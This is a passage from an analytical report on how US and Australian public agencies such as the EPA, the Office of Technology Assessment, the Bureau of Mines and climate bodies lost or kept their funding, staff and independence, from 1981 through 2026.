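Both accounts could be right. Golden interviewed senior people at headquarters, and she warns that staff lower down or in the regional offices may have behaved differently. An inspector who keeps inspecting until the money runs out isn't disobeying anyone. Some of her interviewees may also have played down their own resistance, since most of them thought leaking was improper.

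### Why the cuts stopped in 1983

A few mid-level employees resisted openly. The most prominent was Hugh Kaufman, who worked on hazardous waste. He complained to his superiors that the EPA was spending money improperly and too slowly in Superfund, its program for cleaning up toxic dumps. When that failed, he leaked documents to *The New York Times*, testified to Congress and appeared on the television program *60 Minutes*. His disclosures led to congressional investigations of Rita Lavelle, the appointee in charge of Superfund.

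In December 1982 the House of Representatives cited Gorsuch for contempt of Congress because she had withheld Superfund documents on Reagan's instructions. She resigned in March 1983. EPA employees celebrated by buying all the champagne in a nearby liquor store. Congress also cited Lavelle for contempt, and she later went to prison.

The House probably mattered most. Democrats controlled it throughout Reagan's presidency, so they chaired its committees and could issue subpoenas even though Republicans then held the Senate. But Democratic control had not protected the agency in 1981, when the House approved its reduced budget. Divided government let the EPA's defenders investigate the cuts once they had grounds to do so.

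Kaufman supplied it. Golden thinks the EPA's whole history under Reagan might have been different without the early leaks. The agency investigated Kaufman and put him under surveillance, but he kept his job because of whistle-blower protection laws and a Labor Department consent order. Several of his senior colleagues told Golden that Kaufman had damaged the EPA's reputation as much as Gorsuch had.

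The subject of the leaks also helped. Suspicions about a fund for cleaning up toxic waste are easy to understand, so they are easier to turn into a scandal than a reorganization chart is. When officials withheld documents, the dispute over policy became one over whether they were obeying the law. William Ruckelshaus, who replaced Gorsuch, had the impression that Reagan's main objective for the EPA was now to keep it out of the headlines. Public opinion had not prevented the budget cuts, and it probably mattered mostly by making the scandal politically damaging.

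Legal deadlines protected only the work they covered, and they seem to have had little to do with Gorsuch's fall. In 1972 Congress gave the EPA deadlines for setting limits on industrial water pollution. The agency missed them, environmental groups sued, and a 1976 settlement set new ones. The agency missed further deadlines, and in August 1982 a court imposed another schedule. Thomasian and colleagues found that the administration had arranged its research cuts around this kind of obligation. It kept more of the agency's own scientists, who were needed to write standards on time, and made deeper cuts in outside contracts, which typically paid for long-term health research. From 1981 to the 1984 budget request, spending on outside research fell by 48% in real terms, compared with 22% for the agency's own research salaries and expenses.

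All of this happened within a few months at one agency, so there is no way to measure how much each cause contributed. But the leaks and the Democratic House clearly depended on each other, because without a committee willing to act, Kaufman would have had newspaper stories but no subpoenas.

### What came back

Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, was well known for his part in the "Saturday night massacre" of 1973, when senior Justice Department officials left office rather than fire the Watergate prosecutor. He agreed to return to the EPA on condition that he could choose his own team. He ordered his staff to keep public records of their meetings and calls, and he promoted one of the people on Gorsuch's lists. In January 1984, he told enforcement staff that the agency needed a firm enforcement program. The agency printed his remarks in EPA Journal's *Discharging Enforcement Responsibilities*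 (1984).

Staffing recovered more slowly than enforcement. It rose from 10,832 employees in 1983 to 12,410 in 1985, but did not pass its 1980 level of 13,078 until 1987. By 1988 it had reached 14,442. Congress rejected further budget cuts, but scholars disagree about how fully the earlier ones were reversed.

The White House kept its control over regulation, and OIRA continued to review and delay the EPA's rules. Ruckelshaus proposed limits on sulfur dioxide to reduce acid rain, but gave up the plan after OMB's director, David Stockman, and others in the White House opposed it. Ruckelshaus also left the noise office closed. A former lobbyist who joined the next administration told Golden that, years later, senior staff were still reluctant to speak frankly.

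The 1983 correction therefore restored the EPA's capacity more than its independence. It removed the people who had run the agency badly, but Reagan kept the powers he had used to control its rules.

### The agency since 2025

Lee Zeldin, Trump's EPA administrator, said in 2025 that he wanted to bring staffing close to its level under Reagan. According to E&E News' *Zeldin wants a Reagan-era sized EPA. He already has one*, staffing under Reagan ranged from about 10,800 to 14,400 people, and the agency's core workforce in 2025 was 14,733.

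The EPA had 16,155 employees when Trump took office, by Zeldin's count. The *Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, lists 12,198 in September 2025. That is a loss of 24% in about eight months. The loss is 17% if measured from E&E's lower starting figure, which probably counts a different group of employees. Even a 17% loss exceeds the 14% that the agency lost between 1981 and 1983, and it happened in less than half the time.

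The administration also proposed to cut the EPA's budget by 55%, but Congress enacted $8.8 billion for fiscal 2026, down from $9.1 billion. The decrease is less than 1% if the Superfund taxes that the EPA lists separately are included. By September 2025, however, the agency was already down to 12,198 employees, fewer than the 12,856 the administration had planned for under its 55% cut. Under Reagan, staff numbers fell along with the operating budget, so Congress could slow the losses by restoring the money, but this time the agency lost staff even though Congress kept most of its funding in place.

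Zeldin also closed the Office of Research and Development, the EPA's independent science office, and its replacement sits inside the administrator's own office. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, an EPA official acknowledged that the administration's priorities influence the agency's research (Graham, *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, 2026). Arcand's *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, gives the administration's side, describing continuing work on microplastics, PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) and alternatives to animal testing. The two accounts are compatible, because an agency can keep doing good research on the subjects its political leaders approve of.

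The Clean Air Act requires the administrator to review the main air quality standards every five years, and the old office's scientists wrote the assessments for those reviews. Zeldin also dismissed the outside scientists who advised on the reviews, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Rupturing the Air* (2025). The administrator must still review the standards, but the people who used to supply the evidence are gone or work more directly for him.

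The EPA has stopped publishing some results. Mulkey reported in *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* (August 2026) that the agency was still publishing data on air pollution but had left out its estimates of cancer risk, a key part of the analysis. EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor government environmental data, showed in *EPA's Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026) that the agency took down its main web page on climate change research between September 8 and 10.

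The Justice Department filed only 16 civil complaints against polluters in EPA cases in the year after Trump's second inauguration, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026). The group, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, took the figure from federal court records. The total was 76% lower than in Joe Biden's first year and 81% lower than in the first year of Trump's first term, which implies about 67 and 84 complaints in those years. Even before this administration, EPA employees and recent retirees interviewed for EDGI's *Sheep in the Closet* (2023) repeatedly said that enforcement was sharply down across most or all programs.

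The EPA can impose some penalties itself, and environmental groups can sue polluters directly. But Justice Connection's *Justice Department Hamstrings Environmental Enforcement* argues that neither is likely to fill the gap left by the Justice Department, because some cases fall outside the EPA's powers and private groups must first show that they have a legal right to sue.

Zeldin has gone further than Gorsuch in one respect. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which was the legal basis for its climate rules. When an administrator only cuts enforcement, the next one can still enforce the existing rules. After the repeal, a future EPA would need scientists to assemble the evidence again, and would have to repeat the rulemaking process, before it could regulate on the same basis. Opponents can, however, challenge the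 repeal in court.

### Could 1983 happen again?

*Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the EPA put on leave and investigated close to 150 employees who had signed a letter criticizing the agency's direction, and later fired some and suspended many others. According to SEJ's *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency's Assault on Science* (2026), the agency fired Thomas Luben, an air quality researcher who had worked there for 18 years, for objecting to the closure of research projects. Kaufman also suffered for speaking out, but he stayed at the agency and could still see documents, whereas employees who are fired can say little about what happens after they leave.

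Information has still come out. E&E News obtained the September 2025 staffing figure through a freedom-of-information request, and enforcement totals are public, as they were in Gorsuch's time. But the agency's defenders don't control either chamber of Congress. Republicans have held both since January 2025. Democrats criticized the new science office at the June 2026 hearing, where the administration sent a single witness (Bogardus, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*, 2026). Senate Democrats then demanded that the EPA rehire the people who had signed the letter. A minority can ask questions and write letters, but it generally can't issue a subpoena or hold anyone in contempt.

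Courts have not filled that role. Supreme Court orders allowed the government-wide layoffs of 2025 to continue. A court that enforces a statutory deadline can order the EPA to issue a standard without ordering it to rehire the scientists, and the water pollution schedule of 1982 had the same limitation.

A new majority in either chamber would bring back subpoenas, but the rest of what happened in 1983 might not follow. The case against Gorsuch and Lavelle became a scandal about withheld documents and the handling of public money. The administrator has announced the largest cuts since 2025 openly, with the president's support, so an investigation might reveal little new. Reagan also could have replaced Gorsuch with another loyalist, but he appointed someone the staff trusted because he wanted the bad publicity to end. A president who regards a fight with the EPA as good publicity would have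 less reason to do that.

Even a similar retreat would probably restore less today. In 1983 Ruckelshaus inherited an agency that still had its research office and most of its experienced staff, and enforcement recovered within months. A new administrator trying to repair the EPA now would first have to rebuild the research office. The agency has also lost more staff since 2025 than it did in the earlier cuts, and it took until 1987 to replace those losses.

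## Withdrawing the money: the end of the Office of Technology Assessment

Since 2025 the EPA has lost staff even though Congress kept paying for most of its work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) belonged to Congress, so no president could dismiss its director or choose its subjects, but it closed because Congress stopped paying for it.

Congress created OTA in 1972, when members had to vote on projects such as antiballistic missiles and a supersonic airliner but got most of their technical advice from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint in the House debate that "we in the Congress are constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The founding act made OTA responsible for early warning of the likely effects of new technology, good and bad. It barred OTA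 from running laboratories or test facilities, so the office could only study and advise.

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed OTA and could appoint and remove its director. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 in OTA's last decade, but about 200 people worked there in the early 1990s, counting contractors. OTA cost about $22 million a year, less than 1% of the legislative branch's budget. It produced some 750 publications, from short memoranda to book-length assessments.

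### How OTA produced a study

OTA could start a study only at the request of a committee chair, the board or its own director. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* describes the process. The senior minority member of the committee had to agree, and OTA usually consulted other committees with a claim to the subject before the board voted on the request. A small team then worked on the study for about 18 months, at a cost of around $500,000. It took advice from a panel of people with opposing interests, which for a 1993 study of drug research costs included economists, activists and drug company officials. Outside reviewers criticized the drafts. The finished report went to the committee and normally to the public, although the board could withhold sensitive material.

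In 1983, for example, a committee asked OTA about lie detectors. OTA reviewed all the available research, without doing experiments of its own, and found no scientific basis for using the machines to screen employees. Congress strictly limited employers' use of lie detectors in 1988, partly because of that report.

OTA was less careful about neutrality at first. In the 1970s several board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff. The first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned abruptly in 1977, and the press reported that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, had forced him out to make room for a Kennedy aide. Both men denied it, but a Republican member quit the board in protest. The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on choosing his own staff. When a senator threatened to halve his budget, Peterson recalled answering that he would rather have "half the budget and a credible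 organization."

John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979, kept OTA's staff independent and did not let the agency endorse legislation. Its reports set out policy options without recommending one, so supporters and opponents of a bill could both cite the same study. Some members of Congress found this frustrating. But by 1991, a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more centrist Brookings Institution reported that both parties considered OTA highly credible, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

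### From the 1994 election to the shutdown

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994, after 40 years in the minority in the House. Their campaign platform, the Contract with America, promised to cut House committee staff by a third. In December, Senate Republicans endorsed a plan to cut spending on the legislative branch by $200 million. The new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, wanted to close one of Congress's own agencies to give Republicans the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere, according to *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020).

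The House Appropriations Committee then wrote a spending bill for Congress that gave OTA no money. When the bill reached the floor in June 1995, Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee responsible, moved to restore the money. Amo Houghton, a Republican and the former head of the glassmaker Corning, proposed a compromise that would give OTA $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress.

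AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that the House accepted Houghton's version by 228 to 201 but then refused, by 213 to 214, to put it into the bill. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote, and the leaders agreed to hold the vote again. On June 22 the House voted 220 to 204 to save OTA, with about 30 Republicans in favor. The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that just before the vote, the subcommittee's chairman, Ron Packard, told members that the Speaker opposed the amendment.

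The Senate committee's bill also closed OTA. On July 20 Senator Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, proposed keeping it open with $15 million, and two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, were among his cosponsors. The Senate voted 54 to 45 to set his amendment aside.

Both rescue attempts had to take the money from other parts of Congress's own budget. Houghton's plan took it from the Library of Congress. Packard warned that the library would have to stop a quarter of its cataloging of new books, and the Librarian of Congress, James Billington, lobbied against the plan. Hollings therefore took the money mostly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, and from the upkeep of the Capitol. But GAO was already facing a 25% cut over two years. In the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1995), Hollings pointed out that a single misguided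 missile program had cost $4 billion. Harry Reid, a Democrat who had chaired the subcommittee for six years, called OTA "a luxury" and replied that senators could cut only what was in the bill in front of them.

The House bill had some room. It was $26 million below its spending limit, a gap larger than OTA's whole budget. The Senate bill had less room. It was $38 million below its limit on new funding but less than $500,000 below a separate limit on what agencies would actually spend that year.

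The two chambers had passed different bills, so a conference committee had to write a single version. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) predicted that most of its members would come from the two subcommittees that had written the original bills, and that all but one of the Republicans among them would oppose OTA. On July 27 the conference decided to close the office. The Congressional Record lists $3.6 million for "an orderly shutdown" and shows that the conference took back the $15 million the House had voted to give the Congressional Research Service. The House and Senate could then only accept or reject the whole bill, and neither was likely to reject Congress's entire budget to save one small office.

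President Clinton vetoed the bill in October, saying Congress should not fund itself before finishing the rest of the budget. The veto was not about OTA, and an identical bill became law on November 19, 1995. OTA's money ran out in February 1996.

The method of closing OTA mattered as much as the votes, because Congress had to renew the office's funding every year. The House majority that voted to keep OTA could have blocked a repeal of the 1972 act. But an annual appropriation needed the approval of both chambers, and OTA's supporters had a majority only in the House.

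### Why Congress chose OTA

Graves and Schuman think the cut's symbolic value was by far the most important reason for closing OTA. Their best evidence is David Mason's testimony to a House committee in April 1995. Mason, of the Heritage Foundation, said OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies, but he recommended abolishing it to justify cuts elsewhere. In The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*, Fazio also recalled OTA as "a symbolically important entity to get rid of."

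Congress was shrinking nearly everything it ran, so symbolism doesn't explain why it chose to close OTA in particular. The figures below come from Graves and Schuman, except OTA's, which the Congressional Research Service took from federal budget documents. OTA's figure probably includes contractors.

| Part of Congress | Staff in 1994 | Staff in 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,947 | 1,306 | −33% |
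| Senate committees | 1,094 | 929 | −15% |
| GAO | 4,572 | 3,677 | −20% |
| Congressional Research Service | 835 | 729 | −13% |
| OTA | 197 | Closed | −100% |

The Congressional Budget Office did better than any of these. The Senate bill that closed OTA gave the budget office an extra $2.6 million. Earlier in 1995, Congress had passed a law against imposing unfunded costs on state and local governments. It let members object to a bill if the budget office estimated that those costs would exceed a threshold, so the new majority needed the estimates to make its own reform work. No bill needed a report from OTA to proceed. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, whom Cato Unbound quotes, wrote that OTA's role was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies."

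OTA also served few people. Most members of Congress could not request a study, and the committees that could were losing staff and influence. Reid told the Senate that members' staffs depended on the Congressional Research Service, which had written 11,000 reports the previous year, but not on OTA, which had written about 50. The comparison is unfair to OTA, because many of the 11,000 were short summaries. Even OTA's board was incomplete during the fight, because the House never formally appointed its members in 1995 and only the senators were serving.

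OTA also depended on committee chairs for requests, which limited what it could study. Reid and Connie Mack, the Republican who led the Senate case against OTA, complained that it had never examined the superconducting super collider, a huge physics project that Congress had canceled. Toward the end of the debate, Hollings answered that OTA had to wait for a request, and that the chairs already supported the project and "did not want that study" (Congressional Record, 1995).

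Some Republicans also had a grievance over OTA's work on missile defense. In 1984 OTA published a paper on President Reagan's plan to defend against ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became secretary of defense, wrote the paper, and it did not go through the usual advisory panel. He concluded that the chance of the system working as advertised was too remote to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon and the White House objected, and a Heritage Foundation paper accused OTA of political bias. A much longer report in 1988 estimated that the system would stop at best "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles, and Democrats used it to help scale back the program. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted."

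OTA's budget kept growing for years after these reports and peaked in real terms in 1992. But Democrats controlled the House throughout and could protect it, so the votes in 1995 are better evidence of whether the reports did harm. The Republicans who tried to save OTA included Curt Weldon, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, and Hatch, who had fought bitterly with Peterson in the 1970s over a proposed study of population growth and contraception. Packard and Reid both praised OTA's work while arguing for its closure. Resentment over missile defense probably lost OTA some votes, but missile defense was not its opponents' main argument.

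Packard's case against OTA was that GAO, the Congressional Research Service or outside bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, replied that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at GAO, and that GAO itself relied on OTA for technical material. The House committee's report said that other agencies should take over any functions worth keeping, but the final law cut those agencies' funding too.

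The complaint that OTA was slow was older and seems to have mattered less. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. OTA could also work quickly. Its staff gave briefings and testimony, and after the nerve gas attack in Tokyo and the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, they answered members' questions promptly, according to Senator John Glenn. Still, an assessment that takes 18 months is hard to use in a Congress that lasts two years, which may be one reason so few members would miss the office.

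The evidence suggests that Republican leaders wanted to close something and that OTA was the easiest choice. 220 representatives and 45 senators voted to keep it, so Cato Unbound overstates the point when it argues that OTA's neutrality had left it with few enemies but no constituency. Still, hardly any of its supporters helped write the final bill, and none of them seems to have needed OTA enough to make its survival a condition of passing that bill.

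### A law without an agency

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act. Its rules for the board and the director's salary are still in the United States Code, so Congress could revive OTA by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council.

That has made revival legally simple, but no easier politically. In 2004 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, tried to rebuild some of the lost expertise inside GAO. The House rejected his amendment 252 to 115, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). A proposal to restart OTA itself lost 236 to 191 in 2017. The following year supporters asked for only $2.5 million, about a ninth of the old budget before inflation, and lost 217 to 195. That vote was largely along party lines, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). In 2019 a new Democratic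 majority in the House passed a bill with $6 million for OTA, but supporters had again won only one chamber, and the final law left the money out.

Meanwhile GAO had slowly taken on some of the work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO produced a report on using biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. Congress provided $2.5 million for technology assessment in fiscal 2008. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO set up a separate science and technology team with 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140.

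GAO is only a partial replacement for OTA. Between 2002 and April 2020 it published 16 technology assessments, fewer than OTA typically published in a single year late in its existence. The new team also audits federal science programs and helps with other GAO work. But it is part of a much larger agency than OTA was, and its existence weakens the case for reviving OTA. When the National Academy of Public Administration studied Congress's need for scientific advice at Congress's request, it did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO instead.

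Funding mattered more than a statute to the people who needed technology assessments. In 2020 OTA still had a detailed founding law but no money or staff. GAO's technology assessments had money and staff, although Congress had authorized them only through instructions in committee reports, which are not law.

A unit inside a larger agency shares that agency's opponents as well as its supporters. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut GAO's budget by about half, from roughly $812 million to $415 million. GAO had recently found that the Trump administration was illegally withholding money Congress had appropriated. The cut would have threatened the technology team even though the dispute had nothing to do with technology. Senate appropriators, also led by Republicans, proposed keeping the budget flat, and the law Congress passed in November 2025 did so.

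The House committee's 1995 vote to cut OTA's funding succeeded, but its 2025 vote to cut GAO's failed. In 1995 Senate appropriators wanted the same cut, and the negotiators supported it. In 2025 the Senate committee disagreed, and the final bill needed some Democratic votes to pass the Senate. Far more members also relied on GAO than had relied on OTA, since GAO's audits cover the whole government and committees of both parties request them.

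### Two agencies that got their money back or kept it

The Administrative Conference of the United States shows that an agency can recover from losing its funding. The conference studies how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and recommends improvements. Congress established it by statute in 1964 and stopped funding it in 1995, in the same round of spending cuts that ended OTA. Congress left the founding law in place, as it did with OTA. It renewed the conference's authorization in 2004 and 2008, then funded it, and the conference reopened in 2010.

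OTA's statute also survived, so a surviving statute can't explain why the conference recovered. The conference was much cheaper, at about $2 million a year when it closed, and no other agency had taken over its work. It also had unusually persuasive supporters in Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia, a conservative who had once chaired it, and Stephen Breyer, a liberal, who testified together in its favor in 2004. OTA had admirers in both parties in 1995, but later it was mainly Democrats who supported reviving it. Even with its advantages, the conference took 15 years to return, and an agency closed that long has to hire a nearly all-new staff.

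The Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, has kept its funding. It investigates accidents at chemical plants and recommends changes, but it can't issue regulations or fines. President Trump's budgets repeatedly proposed eliminating it during his first term, and his 2025 budget proposal did so again. Congress funded it each time, including for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026.

A president's budget is only a request, and the members of Congress who write and negotiate the spending bills hold most of the power over an agency's money. Congress closed OTA and the Administrative Conference without any request from the president, and it kept the Chemical Safety Board open despite several requests to end it. An agency that depends on annual funding therefore needs allies on the appropriations subcommittees more than general goodwill in Congress, and OTA had too few of those allies when Congress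 ended its funding.

However, appropriators can't protect an agency from everything. The Chemical Safety Board is supposed to have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. For more than a year from May 2020, it had only one, although Congress was still funding it.

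## What a founding statute protects

In Lewis's data, agencies with a founding statute faced only about half the risk of abolition of those without one, though the Office of Technology Assessment closed with its founding law still in place. Most directly, a statute requires opponents to win a vote in the legislature, often in two chambers with different majorities.

A statute also creates duties that courts can sometimes enforce, as a court did with the EPA's water pollution deadlines. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that judges can compel a federal agency to act only when the law requires a discrete action. A deadline like the EPA's meets that test, but a general duty to coordinate or advise usually doesn't.

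A founding law also gives a legislative committee a stake in the agency, because the committee that wrote the law normally oversees the agency and loses some of its jurisdiction if the agency closes. These are good reasons to seek a statute, and members of Congress have introduced bills to codify the US AI center. But a founding law rarely provides money beyond the first few years, and it can't make a president fill the agency's posts or leave its experts alone.

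### Three science agencies with the same enemies

The three Interior Department science agencies that Republicans targeted in 1995 are a useful test because they did similar kinds of work. None regulated anyone or managed land, according to *Science*, a chapter of the department's 1995 annual report. They differed in legal basis, size and users.

| | Geological Survey | Bureau of Mines | National Biological Service |
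|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress, 1879 | Act of Congress, 1910 | Order of the interior secretary, 1993 |
| Budget in 1995 | $571 million | $155 million | About $167 million |
| Main users | State and local water agencies, energy companies, planners in earthquake zones | Mining companies, miners, federal land agencies | Wildlife managers, fish hatcheries, hunters |
| Result | Survived and gained work from the other two | Closed by March 1996 | Became a division of the Geological Survey in 1996 |

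The threat to the two older agencies came from a list of 71 programs that the House budget committee's Republican staff thought Congress could cut or eliminate. *Watching Government Future Cloudy for USGS, BOM* (Crow, 1995) reported claimed five-year savings of $3.2 billion from abolishing the Geological Survey and $872 million from abolishing the Bureau of Mines. Both figures exceed what the agencies would have spent in five years at their 1995 budgets. They also allowed little for the cost of duties that would continue after the agencies were abolished. Crow pointed out that any functions required by law would have to move elsewhere, so most of the savings would come from cutting personnel.

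The Biological Service was in a weaker legal position. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt had created it by moving researchers out of seven existing bureaus, according to USGS's *NBS Act of 1993*. The House passed the *National Biological Survey Act of 1993* to give it a statute, but the bill went to a Senate committee and never became law. Opponents feared that scientists would find endangered species on private land and that this would lead to regulation. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, describes in *National Biological Survey and “Takings”* an attempt to make the government pay landowners if the agency's information led to restrictions on their property.

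While Democrats controlled Congress, it funded the Biological Service even though the agency had no founding statute. In June 1994 the House voted 255 to 169 against removing the agency's money (League of Conservation Voters, *A New Biological Survey*, 1994). The missing statute became a serious problem after the November election. That December, the wildlife ecologist Ruf (1994) warned colleagues in a set of letters that the agency was especially at risk because congressional leaders had said they would not fund unauthorized programs.

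The letters also show how a statute can help people lobby. One part of the Biological Service, a network of research units at universities in 37 states, did have a law of its own, and its supporters told colleagues to mention this to Congress. They knew the law wasn't enough, because in the early 1980s the president's budget had left the units out for more than three years, and it took a long campaign by the states and universities that used them to get the money back.

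The Bureau of Mines had a much older and broader statute, but Congress closed it anyway. According to the Department of the Interior, Congress used the appropriations process to order an end to the bureau's programs within 90 days. In February, Babbitt had warned that abolition "could happen in an instant" because President Clinton would find it hard to veto a $1.5 trillion budget bill over two or three items (Los Angeles Times, *Babbitt Assails GOP's Plan to Cut 3 Agencies*, 1995). A statute means that opponents need a vote in Congress, but that vote can be on a larger bill that includes the agency's closure.

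About two-thirds of the bureau's programs ended. *Update on the Continuing Functions of the Former U.S. Bureau of Mines* (1997) reports that about 1,200 employees lost their jobs, 12 sites closed and about 600 people moved to other agencies. Some safety research went to the Department of Energy. The Geological Survey took over the bureau's mineral statistics and continued to publish its yearbook.

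The Biological Service had no statute, yet it kept most of its staff when the Geological Survey absorbed it, bringing the Survey around 1,600 employees. An agency of about the same size did not, despite having an 85-year-old statute. The best explanation is probably that Congress objected to the Biological Service as a separate organization more than to most of its research. About 85% of its staff and money had come from the research arm of the Fish and Wildlife Service, whose work states already relied on.

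The Bureau of Mines had users too, and it's harder to say why they couldn't save it. Congress had founded the bureau after a series of mine disasters, and the Department of the Interior credited its technology with helping to reduce deaths in such disasters from 3,000 in 1907 to 98 in 1993. Some members of Congress may have thought the bureau had finished its job, but the Geological Survey survived even though its opponents made the same argument.

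The Survey had unusually many users, and many of them helped pay for its work. In 1995 it worked with more than 1,100 state and local agencies on water studies, and more than half the money for its water studies came from state matching funds or other federal agencies, according to the Department of the Interior. If Congress had closed the Survey, officials across the country would have lost part of a service they helped to fund. Babbitt also campaigned for the Survey in California, where its earthquake research was well known, and said he hoped 15 million Californians would write to Congress.

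The National Research Council's *Future Roles and Opportunities for the U.S. Geological Survey* (2001) attributes the Survey's survival to these users. It relies on Gordon Eaton, who wrote that the users had asked Congress to let the work continue. Eaton directed the Survey at the time, so he knew the fight well but also had reason to stress how much people valued his agency. The Survey was also more than three times the size of either of the other agencies, so it was a convenient place to put their work. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the Survey's size from that of its users.

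Both explanations fit what has happened since. For fiscal 2020, President Trump requested $984 million for the Survey, and Congress gave it $287 million more than he requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)*. The biological work is still vulnerable, 30 years after Congress moved it into the larger agency. E&E News' *Trump cuts would scrap USGS biological research arm* describes a proposal from his second administration to eliminate it, which also appeared in Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative government.

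### Three Australian climate bodies

Statutes made a clearer difference in Australia, where a new government tried to close three climate bodies. The conservative coalition led by Tony Abbott took office on September 18, 2013, after promising to repeal the previous Labor government's carbon price. The next day its environment minister, Greg Hunt, closed the Climate Commission, which had explained climate science to the public since 2011. Labor had set up the commission without a statute, so Hunt could close it without a vote in parliament.

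The Climate Change Authority, which advises on emissions targets, and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public investor in clean energy, were each created by an act of parliament. Abbott's government passed bills to abolish them in the lower house, but it had no majority in the Senate. Labor and the Greens could block the bills there until the Senate's membership changed in July 2014. After that, the government needed the votes of a small party led by Clive Palmer, a mining magnate, who had announced that his senators would vote to repeal the carbon price but keep both bodies.

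Australia's rules made these votes harder to avoid than US rules would have. Section 54 of the constitution requires the bill that funds the ordinary annual work of government to deal only with that spending. The government therefore couldn't use that bill to abolish an agency, as the US Congress had done with the Bureau of Mines. Even so, both bodies survived only because of who sat in the Senate. A government with a majority in both houses could have repealed their founding acts within weeks.

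The three bodies then fared differently. Within days of the closure, the former commissioners relaunched their organization as the Climate Council, a charity that still operates, and raised about A$1 million from the public in roughly a week. Its members kept their audience and gained the freedom to criticize the government, but lost their official status. This route is open to a body that mainly explains things to the public. Donors would find it much harder to replace a laboratory, or an agency that needs access to confidential information.

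The Climate Change Authority kept its legal existence but lost most of its staff. Its chairman, the former central bank governor Bernie Fraser, resigned in 2015, and the government filled the board with its own appointees. In 2016 two members of the Authority, Clive Hamilton and David Karoly, published a minority report accusing the majority of shaping its advice to what was politically acceptable. (The majority could reply that advice no government will follow is of little use, which is an old argument among advisers.)

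The Clean Energy Finance Corporation came through much better, probably because the government couldn't cut off its money through the annual budget. Its founding act credited it with A$2 billion a year for five years, and it also earned returns on its investments. Ministers could still set its general investment policy, and in 2015 they tried to steer it away from wind farms and small solar projects. But the act barred them from ordering it to make or refuse a particular investment. In 2016, Abbott's successor, Malcolm Turnbull, dropped the plan to abolish it.

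The Authority and the Corporation had the same opponents and the same protectors in the Senate, so comparing them shows more about the effect of statutes than the American cases do. The government could not repeal either body's law, but only the Corporation's law also supplied its money. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Corporation was also a profitable investor with business partners who would speak up for it.

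The Authority's statute helped when Labor returned to power in 2022, because the new government could rebuild the Authority without first having to recreate it. A new climate law then gave it further advisory duties. In September 2025 the government followed the Authority's advice and adopted a target of cutting emissions by 62% to 70% from 2005 levels by 2035.

### Commissioners after *Slaughter*

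The US Congress has also tried to protect agencies' independence by statute, and this protection has weakened the most since 2025. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the causes that the law required for removal and told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He also dismissed members of many other commissions, including one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

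The Supreme Court upheld the trade commission firings six to three on June 29, 2026. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the old rule when it designed independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this was the problem, because officials who exercise the president's power have to answer to him. In his words, neither Congress nor the courts "may saddle him with those with whom he cannot work."

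The Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, ruling 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook, a governor Trump had tried to fire, can stay in her job until the lower courts resolve her lawsuit (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The exception rests on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition," and few technical agencies could claim a similar one.

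*Slaughter* may also affect people well below commissioners. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not say whether a president can directly fire an official whom a department head appointed, or whether Congress can still restrict such firings. The ruling may also have implications for civil service protections. The heads of many government laboratories and testing units work under department heads, so these questions could eventually matter more to technical agencies than what happens to the commissions.

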